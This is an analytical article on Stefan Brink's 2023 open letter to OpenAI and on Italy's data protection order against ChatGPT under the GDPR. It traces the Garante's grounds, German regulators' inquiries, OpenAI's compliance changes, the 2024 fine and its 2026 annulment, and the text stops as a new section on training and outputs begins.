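# Stefan Brink on ChatGPT and the GDPR

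## Stefan Brink, the GDPR and Italy's order against ChatGPT

Stefan Brink is a German lawyer who was data protection commissioner of the state of Baden-Württemberg until the end of 2022. In spring 2023 he joined a public argument about whether systems like ChatGPT can comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in German DSGVO), the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018. The US company OpenAI had released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. The matter became urgent on 30 March, when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. This raised the question of whether Germany should do the same. In their April *Open letter to the US company Open AI*, Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023) called the Italian order premature and asked OpenAI to explain its product.

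### Brink's career

Brink had spent about fifteen years enforcing data protection law. Before that, according to the profile *Stefan Brink* by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), he worked for the research service of the Rhineland-Palatinate state parliament, sat as an administrative judge in Koblenz and assisted a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. From 2008 to 2016 he headed private-sector data protection at the office of the Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner. The parliament of Baden-Württemberg then elected him commissioner for six years from 1 January 2017, as the civil liberties group Humanistische Union noted in *Die informationelle Selbstbestimmung und ihre Feinde*. A commissioner heads a supervisory authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR and can investigate, order changes, ban processing and impose fines. Brink therefore had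 first-hand experience of the kind of power the Garante used in March 2023.

Brink held no public office when he commented on ChatGPT, so his comments bound no company and did not state the position of his former authority. His term there ended in December 2022, and DataGuidance's *Baden-Württemberg* (2023) reported that the authority announced the election of his successor, Tobias Keber, on 25 May 2023. Since January 2023 Brink has directed wida, a Berlin research institute on the digitalisation of working life. The institute describes itself as independent but also works with business. DataGuard (2023), a company that sells data protection and compliance services, announced a "strategic collaboration" with it on 25 April 2023.

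Brink and Heinrich Amadeus Wolff of the University of Bayreuth also edit a standard German commentary on data protection law, a reference work that explains the statute article by article. The second printed edition, Wolff and Brink's *Datenschutzrecht* (2022), runs to 1,763 pages. In *Tutti Frutti guaranteed*, an early attack on the Italian order, the Berlin lawyer Niko Härting (2023) cited the commentary's online version on inaccurate data, though another contributor, Schantz, wrote the passage. Härting and Brink co-host "Follow the Rechtsstaat", a podcast on the rule of law, data protection and freedom of information, which mypodcastdata's *PinG-Podcast "Follow the Rechtsstaat"* lists as the podcast of the journal *Privacy in Germany*.

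### How personal data enter a language model

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In March 2023, the free version used GPT-3.5 and the paid version GPT-4. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word or fragment that actually followed becomes more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Later, people write and assess sample answers, and further training brings the model's answers closer to what they prefer.

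To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text after the user's prompt, picks a fragment, adds it and repeats the process. The basic model does not look up records, so it can write a fluent, specific sentence about a person that is false.

The GDPR applies wherever ChatGPT involves personal data, which the regulation defines broadly as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The training data contain the largest quantity. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, summarises what OpenAI told the Italian investigation about its sources. More than 99% of the text for the main training phase came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large, freely available collection of web pages. The rest was licensed or produced by OpenAI. OpenAI said it left out websites with large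 volumes of personal data and did not collect from the dark web. It also said it could not exclude personal information from the start, because the model needs such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. The training data may therefore include information about people who have never used ChatGPT, taken from a blog post, a club's list of officers or a newspaper article.

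Users add more personal data when they give OpenAI their account details and write prompts, which can contain anything from a medical worry to a colleague's e-mail. OpenAI also used users' conversations to train its models further, and let them opt out.

The model's answers are the remaining source. When asked about a named person, a model may repeat something from its training data or produce a statement nobody has made before. Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, drew attention to the second case in *Squaring the Circle* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), written a week after the Italian order. Older data protection cases typically concern the disclosure of existing information about someone, whereas a prediction attaches new information to that person. Ruschemeier thinks this can affect the person's rights even when the prediction is correct.

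### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. The Garante treated OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT.

A controller needs at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 for all processing. Most of them are of little use for training on web text. OpenAI has no contract with the people who appear on millions of web pages, and it could hardly ask each of them for consent. That leaves legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned outweigh it. This balancing takes into account what people could expect when they put something online. Stricter rules apply to the special categories in Article 9, such as data on health, religion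 or political opinions. Ruschemeier argues on Verfassungsblog that legitimate interests cannot justify processing such data. Automated collection from the web does not filter it out.

Prompts need a separate analysis because OpenAI used them for two purposes. A contract with the user may cover using a prompt to produce an answer, but using the same prompt to train the next model needs its own legal basis. The controller must also choose a legal basis before it starts processing the data. The Garante relied on this point in its later proceedings, citing guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's supervisory authorities agree on common positions.

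People can only object to processing they know about, so the GDPR requires controllers to inform them. Article 13 applies where the controller collects data directly from the person, as when a user opens an account and types a prompt. Article 14 applies where the data come from elsewhere, such as text from the web. A privacy notice during registration can inform users, but not the people whose data came from the web, and Ruschemeier thought it impossible to identify and inform each of them given the quantity of text.

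The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, kept up to date, bears most directly on ChatGPT's answers. So do some of the data subject rights, which include access (Article 15), correction (Article 16), erasure (Article 17) and objection (Article 21). In an ordinary customer database, an employee can find a person's entry and change it. A language model has no such entry, because what it learned about a person is spread across the numbers that training adjusted. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by further training, and otherwise kept the information about the person out of the answers altogether. The second method stops a false statement from appearing but does not replace it with a correct one. Ruschemeier concluded in Verfassungsblog that the rights to correction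 and erasure "exist on paper but cannot be enforced" against such models.

### The order of 30 March 2023

The Garante opened its investigation into ChatGPT because of press reports about a software fault. On 20 March 2023, a fault in an open-source software library caused some users to see the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. It also exposed ChatGPT Plus subscribers' names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. OpenAI said this affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, and later said that 440 of the people it had warned were in Italy. OpenAI reported the incident to the Irish supervisory authority because it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland. The Garante received no notification.

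The order does not mention the leak. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which sets two machine translations of the text side by side, shows that the order refers only to numerous media reports about how ChatGPT works. The leak appears in the Garante's press release of the next day, which the German legal publisher Verlag Dr. Otto Schmidt reprinted as *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). The leak therefore prompted the inquiry but was not a ground for the order. The grounds all concern how ChatGPT normally worked, so they matter for every other language model too.

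Decision No. 112, as the order is officially called, is short. It gives four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data and using them to train its algorithms.
- It processed inaccurate personal data, because what ChatGPT stated did not always match the facts.
- It did not check users' ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. Younger children could therefore receive answers wholly unsuited to their development.

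Based on these findings, the order cites breaches of Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR. Article 8 concerns children's consent to online services, and Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems. The order does not specify which finding breaches which article, and it spends little more than a sentence on each. For example, it does not discuss whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, an omission that Härting criticised within days.

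The order was also too sweeping about the information given to users. OpenAI had a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March 2023. The Garante later examined the policy more closely and described its defects more carefully. The policy existed only in English, and people signing up did not see a link to it before they entered their data. It did not adequately tell users that their conversations were used to train the model, and it contained no information for people who did not use ChatGPT. The order's complaint about non-users was correct as originally worded.

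The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases when the full panel cannot meet in time. Such a measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the panel did so on 8 April. Italy could act without waiting for other countries because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. If a company has one, the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country of its main establishment.

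The Garante imposed a "temporary limitation" under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which newspapers called a ban on ChatGPT. The limitation applied to the personal data of everyone in Italy, took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order and was to last while the investigation continued. The Garante cited the missing age check and the breaches taken together as the reasons for this wide scope. The order did not tell OpenAI to switch the service off, but the effect for people in Italy was nearly the same, because ChatGPT cannot answer users without processing their prompts.

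OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to put forward anything that might justify its conduct. If it failed to reply, it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it disregarded the limitation itself, it could also face criminal penalties under Italian law. As a foreign company, OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the order in an Italian court.

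OpenAI chose to withdraw, and visitors from Italy found a notice regretting that it had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy" at the Garante's request, as ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought* reported. DW's *ChatGPT* (2023) called Italy the first Western country to block the chatbot. Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023) reported that OpenAI also told the Garante it was ready to cooperate and look for a shared solution. The withdrawal stopped new prompts from Italy and kept children there away from the service. It could not undo the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on web text about people in Italy, and users elsewhere could still ask about those people.

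## The 2023 open letter: explain the product before banning it

While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, Brink wrote to OpenAI together with Rolf Schwartmann and Axel Voss. Schwartmann heads a research centre for media law at TH Köln, a university in Cologne, and chairs the Gesellschaft für Datenschutz und Datensicherheit (GDD), a German data protection association whose website carries the letter. Voss is a member of the European Parliament and was then his party group's rapporteur for the planned AI Act and the Parliament's rapporteur for a planned AI liability directive. The jointly signed letter does not show which parts came from Brink.

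The letter has no date. It describes the service as still blocked in Italy, so it dates from after the order of 30 March 2023 and before 28 April, when Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*, reported the service's return. There appears to be no newspaper version.

Brink, Schwartmann and Voss's German text, *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, is a better guide to what they meant than the official English version, which goes wrong in two places. In German, they tell OpenAI that it still owes them an explanation. The English sentence, "So far, you have owed us that", could suggest that OpenAI has since provided one. They also write that state supervision should not act "ins Blaue hinein", a German idiom for acting with nothing concrete to go on. The English version uses "out of the blue", which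 means unexpectedly.

### Who admits a technology

The signatories begin by saying that people in the EU use a technology because of a democratically legitimate decision in its favour, guided by values, and not because it exists or because some individuals expect to benefit from it. They add that this decision may restrict how people use the technology. Their example of this approach working is the GDPR.

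This principle goes too far as a description of EU law. No parliament voted on ChatGPT, and the GDPR does not generally require a company to have a product approved before launch. It sets conditions that the controller must meet, and supervisory authorities usually check afterwards. Taken literally, the principle would also count against the signatories' own conclusion, because a chatbot would have to stay off the market until it was democratically approved, which is close to what happened in Italy. The principle fits the rest of the letter only if the democratic decision is existing law, in which legislators have already set the conditions that OpenAI has to meet.

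Brink later made a similar argument with Clarissa Henning in a chapter of Brink, Grimm and colleagues' *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (2024). The chapter is about digitalisation in general and does not discuss ChatGPT. Brink and Henning want society to ask whether a technology is necessary for a given function and whether people consider it desirable. They write that limits on technology, such as limits on facial recognition in public places, are meant to shape technical development and not to prevent it.

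Brink and Henning also argue that people who have to rely on half-truths cannot really decide for themselves about their own data, because they might have chosen differently if they had known everything. In 2023 the signatories had applied much the same reasoning to society, arguing that it cannot make a considered decision about a system that its maker has not explained.

### What the signatories wanted to know

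The signatories say OpenAI had not disclosed how the technology worked, for what purposes it used the data people entered, which data it had fed into the system or how it had programmed the bot. They describe ChatGPT as a neural network that produces probability calculations in human language and so simulates knowledge indistinguishable from human knowledge. In their view, the provider of such a system must explain it precisely.

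This was largely accurate for GPT-4 but too sweeping as a statement about everything OpenAI had published. In its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, the make-up of its training data and the training method, citing competition and safety. The general method was public knowledge, however, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an earlier model, listed the broad sources of that model's training data: Common Crawl, other web pages, two collections of books and Wikipedia. OpenAI also had a privacy policy, although the Garante later found fault with it.

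The signatories gave reasons for most of what they asked:

| What OpenAI should explain | Reason the signatories give |
|---|---|
| The pool of training data, its origin, and the parameters that were decisive in programming the bot | To assess the risk of discrimination, manipulated results and misuse of the data; to let people check the bot's results and reject them if necessary; to create the technical means of monitoring the product |
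| The exact purposes of processing, and whose data OpenAI processes and stores for them | To check whether data protection law permits the processing |
| How the service is to be financed | The same legal check |
| How OpenAI secures the data | No separate reason |
| How far OpenAI anonymises or pseudonymises prompts | Prompts, like search queries, give deep insights into the user's psyche |
| Who is responsible and liable for false or unlawful results | They see no convincing solution so far |

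The request for "parameters" is ambiguous, but the signatories probably meant the choices OpenAI's staff made, such as what they filtered out of the data and which answers they told human assessors to prefer. Those choices affect how the chatbot answers, and people can discuss them. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the internal numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and a list would explain nothing to a commissioner or a member of parliament.

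If OpenAI anonymises a prompt so that nobody can trace it to a person, the GDPR no longer applies to it. Pseudonymising a prompt only replaces the identifying details, for example with a code. Someone who holds the key can still identify the person, so the prompt remains personal data.

The signatories do not explain why they need to know about OpenAI's finances for the legal check. Presumably they wanted to know whether a free service would eventually earn its money from users' data.

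They raise wider worries at the start of the letter, including unsuitable answers for children, fake news, other people's intellectual property, social division and job losses. None of these leads to a specific request later, only to the general call for an explanation.

They conclude that Europe should fit ChatGPT into the existing legal framework and not ban it across the board. They call the Italian order premature but do not rule out a ban. They ask for a prompt reply so that nobody has to prohibit the service and neither OpenAI nor its users face fines. They set no deadline and do not explain which answers, or how long a silence, would justify a ban.

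The letter also leaves out most of the legal questions from the Italian case. It cites no article of the GDPR, names none of the six legal grounds in Article 6 and does not say whether training on web text was lawful. It does not discuss people's rights to access or erase their data, or the duty to inform people whose data came from the web. Its questions about reliability and liability touch on the accuracy principle without naming it. Quoting the letter as Brink's verdict on whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR would therefore misrepresent it.

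### Organisations that use ChatGPT are controllers too

The letter's mention of fines for users follows from an earlier point. The signatories write that companies and public bodies that want to use ChatGPT are themselves responsible for that use under data protection law, and that they need facts from OpenAI to use it responsibly. This mainly concerns organisations and people who use the chatbot for work, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities.

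Suppose a sales adviser is leaving a company. Employees in Germany have a right to a written reference, in which employers traditionally use set phrases to express a grade. A manager types the adviser's name, dates of employment, a remark about a long illness and the grade "satisfactory" into ChatGPT and asks for a draft.

The company decides whether and why to send these data to OpenAI, so it is the controller for that step. It needs a legal basis under Article 6, and the remark about illness also needs an exception under Article 9. It would be wiser to leave that remark out. The company must also be able to tell the adviser what happens to her data.

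The question about purposes matters most here, and the manager needs the answer before typing anything. If OpenAI uses the prompt only to write the draft, it can act as the company's processor, meaning that it handles the data under a contract and on the company's instructions. If OpenAI may also train its models on the prompt, the company is giving an employee's data to another business for that business's own purposes.

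The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) says organisations should not enter any personal data, including data about their own staff, if the terms allow the provider to process data for its own purposes, because they will generally find no legal basis for doing so. It also tells them to opt out of training, which with some services requires a different contract from the free standard version.

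The company also needs to know how OpenAI stores and protects the conversation. In a leak like the one on 20 March 2023, strangers who saw a chat title containing the adviser's name and the word "reference" could infer that she was leaving.

Leaving out her name might not be enough. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's federal and state supervisory authorities, used almost the same case in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz*, its guidance of 6 May 2024. The example is a request for a "satisfactory" reference for an unnamed customer adviser at a car dealership. Such a prompt can still be personal data if somebody can tell which company sent it and when. The manager would therefore also want an answer to the signatories' question about anonymising prompts.

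The origin of the training data would help the manager less, because a list of websites does not show whether this particular draft is true or fair. The manager can find an invented award by reading the draft, but the company would have to compare many drafts to find out whether ChatGPT praises men for leadership and women for diligence. People can assess the risk of discrimination by testing a system's results, so the signatories go too far when they write that this is possible only with knowledge of the training data and parameters. Knowing the training data may still help to explain what the tests find.

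The Datenschutzkonferenz expects organisations to consider how an AI system was trained when they choose one. It may matter whether the provider trained it on personal data, whether there was a legal basis for doing so and whether the system still contains personal data. The authorities accept that organisations usually have no influence over any of this, but still require them to make sure that faults in the training do not affect their own processing. They do not explain how a company that knows nothing about the training could do so. This requirement therefore supports the signatories' case for disclosure.

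If the manager signs a reference containing a false statement, the company is responsible to the adviser. The Hamburg commissioner makes users responsible for checking the results. The Datenschutzkonferenz adds that false results about people can make further processing unlawful, so organisations must check them before using them. Neither document settles whether the company could recover its losses from OpenAI, which is part of what the signatories wanted to know about liability. How OpenAI finances ChatGPT would hardly matter to the manager once the company knew what happened to its prompts.

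The guidance of May 2024 also covers what the company should do before a manager ever opens the chatbot:

- It should give staff clear internal rules, with examples of permitted and forbidden uses, since otherwise they may use such tools on their own initiative.
- It should provide work accounts, so that employees do not have to use private ones and build up a personal profile with the provider.
- It should prefer technically closed systems, in which the provider does not use inputs for further training.
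- It should assess the risks in advance. Many uses of AI will require a formal data protection impact assessment, and a company that did not build the system needs information from the provider to carry one out.

The authorities agree with the signatories that users depend on what the provider tells them. But the signatories asked OpenAI to explain its product, while the Datenschutzkonferenz tells customers choosing a product to make sure that the provider supplies the information. A large customer may be able to insist on that, but a small company often has to accept the standard terms or do without the service.

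### The answers since 2023

OpenAI appears never to have replied publicly to the letter. The GDPR did not require it to give the signatories a general explanation of its product. A controller must give information to the people whose data it processes and to the supervisory authorities, which can order it to answer.

German authorities put similar questions to OpenAI in the same month. DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein* reported that the state's authority published their questionnaire on 19 April 2023. Its commissioner, Marit Hansen, said in AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023) that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out an impact assessment and had the risks under control. They expected a response by 11 June.

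Brink's former authority in Baden-Württemberg announced its own request to OpenAI on 24 April. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI*, the authority reminded providers that they have to explain how and why they process personal data, and with what safeguards. These points are close to the signatories' questions, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted them, and because the letter is undated, it is unclear which came first.

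OpenAI answered the authorities, but even with legal powers they could not get a clear picture from one round of questions. The law firm Loschelder (2023) reported in November that the answers had raised new questions, and that Dieter Kugelmann, who led the Datenschutzkonferenz's AI task force, had drawn up a second questionnaire. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) reported that Rhineland-Palatinate asked 79 questions, with particular attention to sensitive data such as religion and health.

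Some of what OpenAI told regulators later became public, such as the account of its training sources in the Garante's decision of November 2024. That account answers the question about where the data came from in outline, but a blogger cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their blog.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. For models put on the market before then, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

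The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the internet domains from which the provider collected the most content. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domains by volume. They must also state whether they trained on data from users of their own services. The law protects trade secrets and calls for a broad overview rather than technical detail. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

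The summary therefore meets the request for the origin of training data more fully than anything in the GDPR does. It also covers one purpose for which a provider may use prompts, but not how the provider secures or anonymises them. A small club's website that lists its officers may well fall outside the top 10%, so those officers could read the whole summary without learning whether their names were in the training data.

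There has been less progress on liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, for which Voss was rapporteur when he signed the letter.

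## Should Germany have followed Italy's ban?

German authorities could have copied the Italian order. "In principle, such action is also possible in Germany," Ulrich Kelber, then federal data protection commissioner, said in early April 2023, according to *Germany Considers Banning ChatGPT Over Data Privacy Issues* (2023), a blog summary of a Reuters report. He added that the matter could fall to the states, and he announced no plans for a ban. The Garante believed the processing had to stop at once. Brink, Schwartmann and Voss thought the order came too early, and Härting thought it was legally wrong.

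### The case for stopping the service at once

Investigations take a long time. The Garante did not reach its final decision until November 2024, nineteen months after the order. If OpenAI had no legal basis for using people's data, it would have gone on infringing their rights throughout that time. A fine at the end punishes the company but does not undo its use of a child's conversation or a patient's description of an illness.

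Some of the faults were also easy to prove. Anyone could open an account and see that OpenAI did not check ages, or read the privacy policy and see that it did not cover people whose data came from the web. On the legal basis, Article 5(2) GDPR requires the controller to be able to show that it complies, so an authority does not have to work out the company's justification itself.

An urgent limitation is also easy to reverse. On 11 April, twelve days after the order, the Garante agreed to suspend it if OpenAI met a list of conditions. The order also had effects outside Italy. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery thought it might have pushed the EDPB to set up a task force on ChatGPT. In stol.it's *Vorsicht bei ChatGPT*, the South Tyrolean lawyer Notdurfter credited the ban with making data protection in AI an international issue, but left open whether it would stand up in court.

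The ban was less effective at keeping people in Italy away from the service. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio mention reports of a 400% surge in Italian downloads of VPNs, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. They also criticise the Garante for not explaining how it had weighed people's freedom to use ChatGPT against data protection, and believe that talks with OpenAI beforehand could have brought safeguards without a ban. This is plausible, because OpenAI offered to cooperate when it met the Garante by video on 5 April. But its service was already offline in Italy by then, and it might have moved more slowly otherwise.

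### Too early, or wrong in law?

Brink and colleagues call Italy's ban "derzeit unangemessen, weil verfrüht" (inappropriate at present, because premature). Their wording follows the German proportionality test, which requires a state measure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate to its aim. They consider it debatable whether cutting off everyone in Italy was necessary. They object that the ban was not appropriate, because the authorities did not yet have a clear picture of OpenAI's products and how they worked.

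This objection no longer applies once the authorities have their answers. If those answers had shown serious breaches, a German ban would have been consistent with the letter. There is no known interview in which Brink alone discusses a German ban, although the subject may have come up in 2023 episodes of the podcast with Härting.

Härting's objection does not depend on what the authorities knew. "No German data protection official would have dared to do this," Härting wrote on 2 April 2023, and then went through the order ground by ground:

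- **Legal basis.** Training data almost always include some personal data, even for translation software. Requiring everyone's consent would end AI applications in Europe, and the Garante had not explained why OpenAI could not rely on legitimate interests.
- **Information.** The Garante possibly wanted OpenAI to notify each person separately, which no developer could do.
- **Accuracy.** Other AI applications produce wrong results too. Nobody had yet argued that every inaccuracy was a breach that justified an immediate ban.
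- **Age checks.** Article 8, on children's consent, does not oblige an online service to verify its users' ages.

OpenAI could have answered every question in the open letter without meeting any of these points, because they concern what the GDPR demands.

The signatories' point about missing knowledge applies to the legal basis and to accuracy, where an authority needs to know what OpenAI did with the data and why. It is much weaker for the age check and the lack of information for non-users, because the Garante could check both on OpenAI's website. Härting is least convincing on the duty to inform people. Article 14(5)(b) GDPR exempts a controller from notifying people individually where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then take other steps, such as publishing the information, which OpenAI could have done before the order.

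### Questions instead of a ban

Germany has no single data protection authority for private companies. The federal commissioner mainly supervises federal bodies, while each of the sixteen states supervises companies in its territory. A company based in Germany deals mainly with the authority of the state where it has its head office. Loschelder explained that all the state authorities were responsible for OpenAI as long as it had no establishment in the EU. Brink's former authority could have issued an order for Baden-Württemberg, but a nationwide ban would have required the states to act in parallel. On their podcast, Brink and Härting have since discussed a Hamburg initiative to reform this system, but the episode notes from Härting's law firm do not include their opinions.

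The states coordinated their response through the Datenschutzkonferenz and decided to ask questions first. Lutz Hasse, the commissioner for Thuringia, explained in a press release of 14 April 2023 that to assess ChatGPT, the authorities needed to know more about its data sources and algorithms, and about whether OpenAI passed data to third parties with commercial interests. He called this a requirement of the rule of law and warned against hasty assessments, which is close to the signatories' argument. German administrative law also normally requires an authority to hear a company before issuing an order against it, unless the matter is urgent.

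Kelber did not call for a ban either when he advised a Bundestag committee in May. In the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), he asked that developers disclose their datasets and document their systems. He also rejected any requirement that users identify themselves for the protection of minors, because it would make anonymous use practically impossible. The Garante's demand for age verification would therefore have been hard to adopt in Germany, at least if users had to show an identity document.

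Almost seven months after the Italian order, the German authorities were still trying to settle the basic legal questions. In October 2023, Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate sent OpenAI a second round of questions. According to Loschelder, they asked whether OpenAI processed personal data lawfully, whether people could obtain access, correction and erasure, and whether ChatGPT reliably recognised personal data.

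The inquiry led to neither a German ban nor a fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one fine in Europe, issued by the Garante.

### What OpenAI changed for Italy

The Garante set nine conditions on 11 April 2023. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of them, and reported on 28 April that it had done so.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
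|---|---|
| A notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI trains on their data | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| A link to the notice before registration | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| A way for non-users to object to the use of their data | Provided an online form and an e-mail address |
| A way for users to object to training on their conversations | Provided an opt-out form |
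| Correction of false personal data, or erasure where correction was technically impossible | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| Consent or legitimate interests, instead of a contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interests |
| An age gate to exclude minors, based on the age they state | Blocked under-13s; asked users aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
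| A plan for age verification by 31 May, with the system running by 30 September | Hired the company Yoti, which estimates age from a selfie or checks an identity document or credit card |
| A media campaign by 15 May, with content agreed in advance | Gave a newspaper interview and placed notices in two newspapers, without the Garante's agreement |

These conditions address much of Härting's criticism. The Garante accepted that OpenAI might rely on legitimate interests, at least for users' data. It asked for a public notice and a media campaign rather than separate messages to everyone in the training data. It also allowed for the technical difficulty of correcting a language model. Härting was right that the March order explained too little, but the Garante's April demands were mostly feasible.

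People in Germany also benefited, because OpenAI made the objection form available to users across Europe. It introduced Yoti's age checks only in Italy. By the end of April, a German ban could therefore have achieved less than before, and it would have taken away a service that people in Germany could still use. But OpenAI made these changes under pressure from Italy's ban. If every authority had first waited for a clear picture, as the signatories recommended, people in Germany might have got the form later.

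Some problems remained. The conditions did not require OpenAI to retrain its models without the data it had already used. The Garante also objected strongly to the media campaign and later fined OpenAI partly because of it.

### Whether the ban produced the answers

The Garante obtained much of what the signatories had asked for, but it did so through its power to demand information, which is separate from its power to impose a ban. It sent its first questions on 4 April 2023, while the ban was in force, and received the answers 45 days later, on 19 May, three weeks after the service had returned. The German authorities, who had no ban, set a deadline 53 days after publishing their questionnaire. The ban may have made OpenAI more cooperative, but the dates do not show that it produced answers much faster.

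The answers did cover several points in the letter. OpenAI described the sources of its training data and how it tried to reduce the personal data in them. It used Microsoft software to remove personal information during later training, and told the people who labelled data to leave it out. It also said that it used no personal data for advertising, profiling or sales. This partly answers the signatories' question about how the service would make money, although OpenAI described only its practice at the time.

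OpenAI gave these answers to the Garante, and most people could read them only when the Garante published its final decision, with parts blacked out, in December 2024. The ban itself had led to a more limited disclosure much sooner. Within a month, OpenAI published an objection form and a notice that it trained its models on personal data. These helped people who wanted to keep their data out of future training, but did not give a company or a member of parliament the detailed account of data and design choices that the signatories thought necessary.

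### The fine and the move to Ireland

The Garante's final decision, dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December, imposed a fine of €15 million and a six-month information campaign. As the Tribunale di Roma (2026) later summarised it, the Garante held that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the leak of 20 March 2023;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data;
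- informed people inadequately;
- provided no means of checking ages;
- not carried out the media campaign as ordered.

The finding on the legal basis shows that the Garante still had much to learn when it issued the ban. OpenAI's first draft of a data protection impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch, and that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview without expecting a mass consumer service. The Garante did not receive the assessment until May 2023. The signatories were therefore right that the Garante had acted on incomplete knowledge, but what it learned later strengthened its case.

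The court's summary does not include the accuracy principle or Article 8, and it connects the age checks with the general duties in Articles 24 and 25. This would fit Härting's criticism of the accuracy and Article 8 grounds. However, Chiara (2025), in a law journal report on the decision, lists both among the breaches.

By the time of the fine, OpenAI had an establishment in the EU. It had founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. That day, the subsidiary also became the controller for users in Europe, as ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* had reported in advance. The Irish authority therefore took the lead under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", and the other countries' authorities now cooperate with it. In May 2024, for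 example, Austria's authority told the privacy organisation noyb that it would send a complaint about OpenAI to Ireland if conciliation failed, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

The Garante thought it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and passed only continuing ones to Ireland. The Rome court disagreed and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with those. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also thought jurisdiction should not depend on first deciding what kind of breach had occurred.

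The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections, so the judgment does not settle whether OpenAI broke the GDPR. The court also did not review the 2023 ban. Nothing in its reasoning casts doubt on the Garante's jurisdiction at that time, since the court accepted that the Garante could still lawfully open the penalty proceedings in January 2024.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment, warns that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did around the launch. It doubts that Ireland can act on conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. The court did not explain how Ireland could, but noted that other authorities had already sent their files to Dublin. It did not name them, so it is unclear whether any were German.

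Loschelder predicted in November 2023 that the German inquiry would continue even if OpenAI established itself in Ireland, because it also concerned past conduct. The Rome judgment supports the opposite view, although it does not bind German authorities or courts. This uncertainty is a drawback of waiting that the letter does not address. The German authorities sent their second round of questions in October 2023, and less than four months later the lead passed to Ireland. Since then, a German state that wanted to stop ChatGPT on its own would normally have to use the urgency procedure in Article 66 GDPR, which allows provisional measures for no more than three months.

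## Can training and outputs comply with the GDPR?

The open letter did not ask on what legal basis OpenAI had trained its models. Brink came closer to that subject on 5 November 2024, when he attended an EDPB hearing on AI models. The Irish supervisory authority had asked the EDPB for an opinion, against the background of Meta's plans to train AI on posts from Facebook and Instagram. Brink reported on the hearing two weeks later, in episode 103 of the podcast with Härting. The episode notes, which mypodcastdata reproduces, list four questions before the EDPB:

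- Do AI models contain personal data?
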